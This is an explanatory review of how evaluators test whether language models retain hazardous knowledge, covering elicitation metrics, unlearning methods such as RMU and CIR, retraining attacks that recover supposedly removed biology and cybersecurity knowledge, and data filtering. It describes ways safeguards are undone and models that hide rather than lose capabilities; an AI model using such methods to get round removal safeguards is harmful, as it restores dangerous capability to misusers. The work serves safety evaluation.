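Repeating the calculation with training sets of different sizes gives more evidence. In elicitation, EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows, because the early examples provide nearly all the benefit. In teaching, it may rise at first. Suppose a task involves 20 separate concepts, each example illustrates one at random, and the model can't do the task well until it has seen them all. Seeing them all takes about 72 examples on average. As the training set approaches that size, each new example becomes more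 useful, and beyond it, further examples become increasingly redundant.

### Experiments with known prior knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested these predictions on several model families, using tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

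The most convincing experiments controlled what a model knew beforehand. According to the preview in the EDL paper, the researchers taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before fine-tuning them on the target task. The target task then required only elicitation instead of teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers changed the models' prior knowledge themselves, this result is much better evidence than a correlation between low EDL and apparent knowledge. In another experiment, they shuffled the training answers at random, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

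Donoway and colleagues also studied adapters, small sets of added weights that take less compute to train than the whole model. An adapter does noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once it has to absorb too many bits per weight. That limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight in elicitation and more than 1 in teaching. The gap might eventually help evaluators tell the two apart, but the researchers say the theoretical basis for the limits is still an open question.

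The preview lists models from 1 billion to 14 billion weights, and the tasks were harmless. One could reasonably expect suppressed hazardous knowledge in a large model to produce a similar pattern, but these experiments didn't test that. The models also had no training meant to make their abilities hard to recover. Such training could raise the EDL of a model that still has the knowledge, and so make elicitation look like teaching.

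### Why a low EDL can mislead

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and the data. A higher learning rate, which makes each weight adjustment larger, may produce a better final model but worse predictions during training, and both affect EDL. Donoway and colleagues think this dependence reflects real differences in how efficiently algorithms learn, but it makes an EDL of 5 bits hard to interpret alone. The tested model and the comparison model need to be trained with the same settings, ideally across several sets in case one set favors one of the models.

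Small EDLs are also sensitive to errors in the test loss. If the true test loss of the 1-bit model in the table were 0.11 bits instead of 0.10, its EDL would be zero. An evaluator therefore needs a large set of held-out questions and should repeat the training with the examples in different orders to see how much the result varies.

Learning a format can also look like elicitation. Suppose the correct reply to a question is the single letter B, but the model tends to begin with "The answer is". One or two examples correct this and the loss drops sharply, whether or not the model knows anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same questions with shuffled answers also helps. That copy learns the format but nothing about the subject, so any improvement is an estimate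 of how much the format contributed.

### A matter of degree

Even a perfect measurement might not sort every case into elicitation or teaching. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes those behaviors more likely and creation, which roughly corresponds to teaching, if it makes new behaviors practically reachable. They stress that the boundary depends on the budget, the model and the sampling method.

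Their mathematics shows why there may be no natural place to draw it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the program rewards good responses but penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best possible result gives response y the probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. For a response that begins with a probability of one in a thousand to become as likely as all the others combined, its reward must exceed theirs by about 7β. If it begins at one in a trillion, the advantage has to be about 28β. The required advantage keeps growing as the response gets rarer, but it never jumps, and a language model gives at least a tiny probability to most strings of text. A response at one in a thousand would turn up in ordinary repeated sampling, and one at one in a trillion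 never would in practice. Somewhere between them, a person with a given budget stops being able to find it.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, meet the same difficulty with a different measure. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task, with and without access to the model's weights. The information that the weights θ contain about task T at score δ is the difference:

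I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program that works, but any working program sets an upper limit on it. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, given access to a model's weights, performed strongly on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Models that had finished only the first stage of training could also perform strongly, but often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. Further training by the developer cut the program size needed by several orders of magnitude. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length below which a model's adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score.

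Their result is also a reason not to call every small addition elicitation. At one byte per character, 151 kilobytes is roughly 25,000 words of English. That is far less than it takes to build a translator from nothing, but more than enough to write out a hazardous procedure in full.

Evaluators can report a degree of possession when the evidence doesn't support a yes or no. Suppose a tested model absorbs 20 bits before reaching a certain test loss, and a comparison model given the same training absorbs 45. The tested model probably had part of the ability and learned the rest. The 25-bit difference is an estimate of what its original training contributed. Whether that contribution counts as possession depends on the budget the evaluator set before the test.

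## Testing a claim that unlearning removed the knowledge

A developer who says that unlearning removed a piece of hazardous knowledge is claiming that none of it remains in the weights. Evidence that the model retains part of the knowledge therefore refutes the claim, even if it doesn't settle whether the model crosses a danger threshold. Claims based on common unlearning methods are especially vulnerable to such evidence, because these methods train a model to stop revealing the facts without first finding where it stores them.

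### How gradient difference and RMU work

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on the text it reads. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, does the reverse on text that the developer wants the model to forget. Because this can wreck the model's other abilities too, gradient difference adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep. In the version that Deeb and Roger tested, the training program minimizes

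L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

where L_forget is the loss on the text to forget, L_retain is the loss on the text to keep, and α sets the weight of the second goal. With α at zero, the method is plain gradient ascent.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is the method that Li and colleagues published along with the WMDP benchmark. It works on the model's hidden states instead of its output. Before training, the developer chooses a length c and the program draws a random direction u, and both stay fixed. The program then trains the model so that hazardous text produces hidden states close to c × u at one chosen layer, while harmless text produces the same hidden states as before:

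L = average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the hidden state for text x in the model being trained, h₀(x) is the one in the original model, x_f is text to forget, x_r is text to keep, and ‖·‖² is squared distance. If the training succeeds, the later layers receive much the same vector whatever the hazardous question is, so they have little information for producing an answer.

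Neither formula measures whether the model still stores a fact. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Gradient difference meets its objective for this fact once the model gives "1980" a very low probability when asked for the year. Training could achieve this by erasing the link between the game and the year, or by keeping the link but changing how the model uses it. The model would score equally low on a quiz in both cases.

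### Evidence that the knowledge was still there

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, two researchers examined a model of 7 billion weights that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. When they gave it hazardous questions, its hidden states suddenly grew much larger at the layer that RMU targets, and it wrote gibberish. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from the treated model's and averaged the difference over a set of prompts. They then stopped the treated model from using the direction of that average difference.

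This edit recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. An average over a handful of prompts is unlikely to have carried the answers over from the original model, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the treated weights. The edit would be pointless as an attack because it requires the original model, but it helps explain how RMU works.

The researchers attribute the unrecovered accuracy to a deeper kind of unlearning. The failure of one simple edit to restore it is weak evidence for that, and Deeb and Roger later retrained the same model and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

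Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the supposedly removed hazardous capability from unlearned models. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that when unlearned models gave wrong answers, their output often no longer depended on the key words in the question. Emphasizing those words recovered many of the correct answers without changing the weights.

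### The retraining test, step by step

Many earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned the removed material. Deeb and Roger object that these tests have no reliable baseline, because no particular number of training steps separates recovering a fact from learning it again. Comparing EDLs with those of another model is one way to supply a baseline. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by never showing the model the facts on which they score it. Their test has five steps:

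1. Choose independent facts. Someone who knew all but one of them, along with everything else in the training data, should have no realistic way to guess the last one. The years in which Pac-Man came out and Juan Carlos I became king of Spain are an example.
2. Split the facts at random into two sets, T for training and V for validation. Deeb and Roger divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions and used four parts as T and one as V.
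3. Unlearn both T and V. They did this with plain sentences stating the facts, so that the model would have to unlearn the facts and not just a quiz format.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T, this time with multiple-choice questions.
5. Score the model on V.

If the unlearning only made the model avoid a whole group of facts, retraining on T should undo the avoidance and bring back the facts in V too. If the unlearning removed the facts, the model couldn't learn V from T. In the example, retraining the model on Pac-Man's release date can't teach it when Juan Carlos became king.

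The evaluator also has to retrain the original model in the same way, to see how well a model that certainly knows the facts does afterwards. A third run, on a model that never learned either set, checks that the facts are independent. If they are, training that model on T should not improve its score on V.

Deeb and Roger retrained at six learning rates, for six passes through the data each, and kept the best score. They averaged the results over two choices of V. Keeping the best score makes sense for estimating what an attacker could achieve, but it also favors lucky results, so evaluators should select the comparison models' scores in the same way.

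### Results on facts from ordinary training

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts to forget | How the model had learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The years of major events in the 20th century | Ordinary training |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped so that the groups share little information | Ordinary training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Ordinary training |
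| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for randomly generated names | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

The test used only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. A deliberately strict filter removed the rest to exclude near-duplicates, where training on one question would give away another, and questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code does. Most of the questions it removed had neither problem.

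Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. All three methods lowered accuracy on the facts to forget, but training on incorrect answers lowered it less than the other two. On the three datasets of facts from ordinary training, retraining on T brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three methods. The recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original model's after the same retraining, was at least 88%.

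The methods may have failed because applying them more strongly would have damaged the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this by making RMU stronger on the Years dataset. Even when accuracy on the material to keep had dropped to 25%, which would make the model nearly useless, retraining brought back most of the years.

They also tried the test on RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's hidden states to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they got the protected model to score as well as the original did after fine-tuning. A developer who reports that a model resisted retraining should therefore say how many settings the testers tried.

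### What a recovery rate means

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unlearned model scores 0.62 on V after retraining and the original model scores 0.70. The recovery rate is

0.62 / 0.70 = 89%

On four-option questions, though, a model that knew nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing. Its recovery rate would be 0.25 / 0.70 = 36%, which could easily give the impression that a third of the knowledge had survived. Subtracting chance from both scores removes this problem:

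(0.62 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 82%

On the corrected scale, a model that retains none of the knowledge scores zero on average. The correction matters more when the original model scored lower. If it scored only 0.50, an uncorrected rate of 88% would correspond to a corrected rate of 76%. Deeb and Roger's conclusion still holds, because 76% is far from removal, but "at least 88%" is not the share of facts that remained.

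Both figures also have a margin of error. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in each accuracy at up to 5.5 percentage points, since two runs of 157 questions give only 314 answers. If the invented score of 0.62 had that margin of error, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 70% to 94%, even treating the original model's score as exact.

As with other tests, a model that never learned the facts, such as one trained on filtered data, is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing. When Deeb and Roger trained the original Llama on some of the random birthdays and tested it on others it had never learned, its highest score was 31.2%.

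### The birthdays that retraining couldn't recover

An early version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that retraining also recovered the random birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They fixed the dataset and repeated the experiment. This time, recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but still high for RMU.

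A recovery rate of 35% is close to what a model that retained none of the information would get. In another of the paper's experiments, a model trained on random birthdays reached 98% accuracy. If the original model here did about as well, a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of 34%, only slightly above the 31.2% of a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. On this dataset, two of the three methods seem to have removed most of the information.

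The favored explanation is that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which later training can easily reverse. Deeb and Roger cite Jain, Kirk and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models kept much of an ability they seemed to have lost. The model had learned the birthdays in a brief round of fine-tuning, so unlearning may only have had to undo that round, whereas facts from ordinary training are part of the weights that the model's other abilities depend on.

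Another possible explanation is that random facts are easier to erase. A birthday has no connection to other facts in the model, so the model may memorize each one in isolation, where unlearning can remove it cleanly. If that were the main reason, recovery on the Years dataset should fall between recovery on the birthdays and recovery on the MMLU and WMDP facts, because the exact year of an event is also fairly isolated. But the years came back about as fully as the MMLU and WMDP facts. This favors the explanation based on fine-tuning, although a single dataset can't settle the question. A better experiment would scatter random birthdays through a model's original training text and then try to unlearn them.

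For now, success at unlearning fine-tuned facts is poor evidence that a method would remove hazardous facts learned in ordinary training. Much unlearning research has this weakness, because many benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented people or books and then test whether a method removes that knowledge. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on facts learned in ordinary training instead.

### Whether the test can be too strict or too lenient

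If a developer could cut every fact about the Harry Potter novels out of a model and leave everything else untouched, the gap might be so precise that a little training on some of the facts would let the model reconstruct the rest. The retraining test would then falsely indicate that the model had still contained the removed facts.

This is a reasonable worry about connected facts, such as the events of a plot, and is one reason the test requires independent ones. It is less convincing as a defense of unlearning. If someone can infer the missing facts from the pattern of what is missing, the weights still contain information about them. The method therefore fails the mutual-information criterion, and an attacker could exploit the same pattern.

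The test can also be too lenient. It works only if unlearning hid T and V in the same way, so that undoing it for one undoes it for the other. A model might learn to hide individual facts separately. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The first half didn't change during unlearning, so the information must still have been there. To force the model to hide individual birthdays, they also trained it to keep answering questions about others.

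After unlearning, the model got 35% of the targeted birthdays right and 82% of the untargeted ones. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the other targeted birthdays back to 83%. The test therefore works against at least one kind of selective hiding. Deeb and Roger expect it could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer.

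It also doesn't cover skills such as writing code, which nobody can easily divide into two independent halves.

### Right answers without good explanations

Recovery rates count correct choices among four options, so they can include answers the model can't explain. In a small, informal experiment with public unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, a researcher restored some correct answers by removing a direction from the models' hidden states, much as in the research note on RMU, and then asked the models to explain those answers. The explanation supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for a model treated with RMU and 47% for one treated with a variant of RMU. The other explanations contradicted the answer, made no sense or didn't support it.

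Those percentages are weaker evidence against recovery tests than they appear, because the explanations supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along. Much of the incoherence was therefore damage from the unlearning, which the edit didn't repair. The samples were small, and the figures come from an edit to the hidden states, so they shouldn't be used to adjust Deeb and Roger's 88% downward.

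The same researcher also fine-tuned the RMU model on school mathematics problems. Its score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model biology, so this is strong evidence that the biology was still in the weights.

If a model reliably picks the right option on questions it couldn't guess, its weights contain information about the answers, and the claim of removal is false even if the model's explanations are nonsense. An estimate of uplift also needs to assess the explanations, because a correct option with a nonsensical explanation is of little use to an attacker.

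### MUDMAN

Since Deeb and Roger published their test, several groups have proposed methods meant to remove knowledge more durably. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that copies the model during unlearning and trains the copy on the material to forget, as an attacker would. The method then calculates which weight changes would make the copy forget that material and applies them to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suggest that this works because the copy reactivates knowledge that ordinary unlearning has only made dormant and that further unlearning could no longer target.

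They also filter the changes to protect the model's other abilities. Let g_u be the change to a weight that unlearning calls for, and g_r the change that would improve the model on text it should keep. The program applies

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

So if unlearning would raise a weight and the text to keep would lower it, the program leaves that weight alone.

The researchers tested MUDMAN on three models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. After unlearning, they retrained each model on the kind of material it was supposed to have forgotten. For hazardous biology, this was text about molecular biology. They report that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method built to resist tampering, although they left out TAR's first stage to make the two comparable.

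This shows that MUDMAN makes relearning harder, at least in very small models. It doesn't show how much knowledge remained after unlearning, because the retraining text may have taught the models some new biology as well as restoring what they already knew. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge this and say Deeb and Roger's test could show whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

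### CIR

Sondej and Yang (2025) used that kind of test in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that most unlearning fails because it damages general concepts that many facts share. In a small model, the weight changes for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target fact. The unlearning may have weakened the model's general concept of a capital and left the link between France and Paris in place. If so, an attacker who retrained the model on other capitals would repair the shared concept, and the model would again recall that Paris is the capital of France.

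CIR tries to change only what is specific to the fact. A weight update depends on the activations that enter a layer and on the gradients that flow back through it. The program finds the directions that are most common among these across many texts, and removes them before calculating the update. For an activation a, after removal of the average direction, the calculation is

a_pure = a − (a·p₁)p₁ − (a·p₂)p₂ − … − (a·p_k)p_k

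where p₁ to p_k are the k most common directions. Sondej and Yang used 24 for activations and 36 for gradients.

They also stop unlearning early, once the model's loss on text it should retain has risen by 0.1%. In 50 unlearning runs, a fine-tuning attack generally reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, while earlier forgetting lasted. They suggest that this explains Deeb and Roger's results, since those experiments allowed much more damage. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error on one model and one subject, so it may differ for others.

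The main test of CIR, an unlearning method, used the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The model first unlearned all the facts in a set of WMDP questions. It was then retrained on 80% of those facts for 100 passes and scored on the remaining 20%. CIR reduced accuracy after this retraining attack 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

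These ratios exaggerate CIR's advantage because the competing methods achieved almost nothing. A ratio of 80, for example, could come from accuracy drops of 32 and 0.4 percentage points, or of only 8 and 0.1 (invented numbers). Other results in the paper give a better sense of scale. In a search for the best layers to change, CIR brought accuracy on cybersecurity questions after the attack as low as 37%, while the strongest competitor left it between 55% and 57%. A version of CIR without any training on text whose content the model should retain ended at 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity. These versions of CIR left accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing, though Sondej and Yang say the full method did better.

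Part of the remaining accuracy may not reflect knowledge. Among the cybersecurity questions on which the attack helped, the longest option was correct 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. Retraining could have taught the model to prefer long answers without restoring any knowledge, though this evidence rests on 28 questions.

CIR has the best evidence of removal among the newer methods, because it passed a test on different facts that the model had learned in ordinary training. The evidence is still narrow, since the final evaluation used 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions, and Sondej and Yang estimate that real safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. They also found that the changes that unlearned the French capital in English carried over weakly to some other languages (16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese), so an evaluator should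 ask for supposedly removed facts in several languages. An independent retest should also try many learning rates, given how RepNoise failed.

### PINT

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, take a more mathematical approach. A model predicts each token from its final hidden state, so it can't reproduce a memorized passage unless those hidden states are related to the tokens that follow. Their method, PINT, trains the model to break that relationship. It minimizes a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC:

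HSIC = (1/m²) × tr(K H L H)

Here m is the number of tokens to forget in a batch of text. The table K shows how similar the hidden states are for each pair of their positions, L shows whether the two positions have the same next token, H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. HSIC is high if similar hidden states tend to precede the same token, and zero, apart from sampling error, if the hidden states are independent of the tokens.

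Shkabrii and colleagues prove that HSIC, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model, limits how far the model can beat guesswork in reproducing the forgotten text. They also ran a wide range of tests:

- On Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, PINT cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.2 points.
- In a set of fictitious people, PINT made a model forget occupations and still answer 97% of questions about the same people's university subjects. RMU cut that figure from 99% to 19%.
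- Linear probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from the hidden states after PINT than after any of the six other methods in the comparison.
- PINT made random noise from a model's original training undetectable, at a cost of 9% of the model's performance on ordinary text by their measure. The best competing method lost 37%.

The noise result is the most relevant to removal. Noise in the inputs for some training passages left a trace in how the model responds to small changes in those inputs. The test looks for that trace directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the model will answer questions. But this faint trace is very different from a fact the model can state, and unlearning could erase either one without the other.

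The remaining results are weaker evidence of removal. Low WMDP scores could mean that the knowledge is hidden rather than removed, and the model learned about the fictitious people through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger note that probes also fail to find knowledge in RMU models when jailbreaks can still extract it. None of PINT's tests retrained the model on some of the facts and scored it on the others.

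The theory doesn't fill this gap either, because it concerns the information about the next token in the final hidden states when the model reads certain text, whereas a claim of removal concerns the weights. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that if RMU's objective is small at the final layer, HSIC must be small there too. A model could therefore do well on PINT's measure by mapping all hazardous text to one meaningless vector, with the facts still in its earlier layers. Shkabrii and colleagues say that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove the information can never be recovered. Retraining the 70-billion-weight model on half of the unlearned cybersecurity facts and scoring it on an independent half would test removal much better than its score of 27.6% does.

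## Knowledge filtered out of training but still derivable or supplied

A model trained on filtered data is the closest researchers have to a model they know lacks certain knowledge. It may still produce a hazardous answer, either by working it out from documents the filter let through or because a user put the answer in the prompt.

### The filtered models of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of research papers on the unwanted subjects. Their strict filter dropped every document the list flagged. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which selected the ones to drop.

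On labeled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those it was meant to catch, and about half of what it flagged was harmless. The main training text had more than 400 million documents, so some unwanted ones probably got through, and even with this filter it is only approximately true that the model never saw the material.

The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens of text, so the unfiltered model is a very good comparison. The table gives scores on two versions of the WMDP biology test. In the second version, the evaluator never shows the model the four options together, and counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

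| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Answers scored separately (1,076 questions) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strictly filtered model did no better than chance when the options were hidden, but on multiple choice it scored ten points above chance, which is far too much for luck. Some of that margin is probably test-taking skill, because scores often went up when O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training of filtered models, which can't have taught them correct facts. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra practice on harmless multiple-choice questions raised a filtered and an unfiltered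 model by about two points each.

These scores also affect how to read a test of unlearning. On the full set of 1,273 questions, the strictly filtered model scored 39.9%, while the similarly sized unlearned model of Li and colleagues scored 31.2%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But a model that scores below one that never learned the subject has probably learned to avoid the right answers or suffered general damage, neither of which is the same as not knowing the subject.

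### What resistance to retraining measures

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on 24,453 papers related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit-breaking. A second experiment, which fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, is more informative about possession because that text taught them nothing about the subject. Circuit-breaking soon stopped working, so the models it protected had still contained the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, as one would expect if they had no such knowledge to recover.

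A run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since WMDP and its document collections cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who has to supply the documents is teaching the model what they contain.

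*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that filtering caused the resistance. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, and fine-tuning changes some sets faster than others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the published *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs, then trained the models briefly on WMDP questions. The rewritten filtered model reached 69.3% on the questions it trained on, against 68.9% for the original unfiltered model. On held-out questions it reached 54.0%, against 60.0%. A different rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

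They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three runs per model with one simple training algorithm, and they limit the result to those runs. The six-point gap on held-out questions may or may not be real. But they show that the speed of relearning depends on things other than what the weights contain.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during the model's original training. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as many tokens of such text as a model that was only filtered. But gradient ascent uses the unwanted text, so the model's weights could carry more information about that text than a filtered model's weights do, even though the model is slower to retrain.

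### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use information in the prompt that they hadn't learned in training. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one who had it. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

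*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even after exact unlearning, which would leave a model as though it had never trained on the unwanted data, anyone could supply the data again in a prompt. The model would then behave as if it knew the data, so developers would also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs during use.

Adding circuit-breaking made the filtered models resist answering even when the abstract contained the answer. No defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in a closed model that can use the filtered knowledge only when it is supplied, because the provider could connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users.

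If a model copies a correct answer from an abstract in its prompt, that is no evidence that it already possessed the knowledge. In a less clear-cut case, a user might supply fifty pages that contain the answer only in pieces, and the model might have to pick out the relevant ones and fill a gap from its own training. An evaluator with a filtered and an unfiltered model, like O'Brien's pair, could give both the same fifty pages. If the unfiltered model does much better, the difference is an estimate of what the filtered-out documents contribute.

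### What follows from permitted knowledge

Filtering works best on content that a model can't reconstruct from the rest of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues examined small models from earlier research whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because it depends on precise facts that each appear in only a few documents, while toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any exact fact.

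Some scientific facts also follow from others. Rosati and colleagues describe the removed documents as a random sample D_H, drawn independently of the permitted text, and the trained weights as Θ. Complete filtering then guarantees that

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

The weights contain no information about which documents the filter removed. Rosati and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure everything the model knows about the harmful task, because safe text can support the task too. Deeb and Roger judge removal by I(Θ; Y), the information that the weights contain about an answer Y. This can be well above zero in a filtered model if permitted documents imply the answer.

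Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, study the same problem in unlearning. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that they have the same parents, and can infer the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore unlearn some of the supporting facts as well. Their method has three steps:

1. Search outward from the subject of the target fact, asking the model what it knows about each person or thing it mentions. The search also picks up names that appear in the model's internal activity but not in its replies.
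2. Keep only the chains of facts that really imply the target and that the model knows with reasonable confidence.
3. Choose the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, and unlearn those along with the target.

The last step is a minimum cut, a standard problem about networks. If C is a set of facts that breaks every chain, and u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, the method picks

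C* = the C with the smallest sum of u(t) over the facts t in C

Wang and colleagues use confidence as a stand-in for the damage done by removing a fact.

### A minimum cut in an invented town

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Tobin's shop is in the town of Westmere. The model also knows seven related facts. These facts and the confidences are invented for this example.

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
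|---|---|
| The shop shares a building with Ines's studio | 0.90 |
| Ines's studio is on Mill Lane | 0.80 |
| The shop is above a bakery | 0.70 |
| The bakery is on Mill Lane | 0.60 |
| Mill Lane is in Westmere | 0.95 |
| The shop is in the Old Mint | 0.40 |
| The Old Mint is in Westmere | 0.90 |

Three chains lead from the shop to Westmere: through Ines's studio and Mill Lane, through the bakery and Mill Lane, and through the Old Mint. Unlearning all seven facts would break all three, with a total penalty of 5.25. The first two chains both need the fact that Mill Lane is in Westmere, so removing that fact breaks both with a penalty of 0.95, compared with at least 1.40 (0.80 + 0.60) for breaking them separately. Removing the shop's link to the Old Mint breaks the third chain with the smallest penalty, 0.40. The minimum cut therefore consists of these two facts and has a total penalty of 1.35.

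If the search never finds the Old Mint, the method removes only the Mill Lane fact, and the model can still place the shop in Westmere. Confidence is also a crude measure of damage, because people may ask about Mill Lane for many reasons unrelated to Tobin. And a user with a street map can supply the missing fact in the prompt, so the model can complete the chain.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two models, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels for each. They scored each chain by its weakest fact. A chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise it scores the proportional drop in the chain's confidence, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.15 scores 0.75. Across five unlearning methods on Qwen3.5-27B, scores were 0.56 to 0.84 for unlearning only the targets, 0.88 to 0.94 for the minimum cut, and 0.94 to 0.97 for unlearning every supporting fact the search found.

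Unlearning every supporting fact severely damaged the second model, a 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4. With gradient ascent the score reached 1.0, but the model no longer gave its original answer to any question about nearby facts and got every question on a reasoning test wrong. The minimum cut scored 0.69 and preserved about 90% of the nearby answers.

These scores come from multiple-choice questions that include an "unknown" option, so a model that only avoids the right answer gets full credit. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent and similar methods, which often hide facts without removing them, and didn't retrain the models to see whether the broken links came back. The search was also incomplete. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, while a graph built from the novels contained 2,794. On Qwen the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

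The study is still good evidence that unlearning a fact alone can leave many of the facts needed to reconstruct it. For hazardous biology, these supporting facts would include much of an ordinary degree course, so a developer who removed enough of them to block every derivation could make the model useless to biologists.

### Biological models trained without viral data

Filtering training data is a common safeguard for models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of text. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from the training data.

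Fine-tuning on related viruses quickly restored some of what was missing. When the fine-tuning data included other species of the same genus, the model learned within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one processor, to predict sequences from a held-out species about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus, 1,000 steps reduced the prediction error by about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. The rapid recovery therefore seems to have depended on close relatives in the fine-tuning data, which makes it look more like teaching than elicitation.

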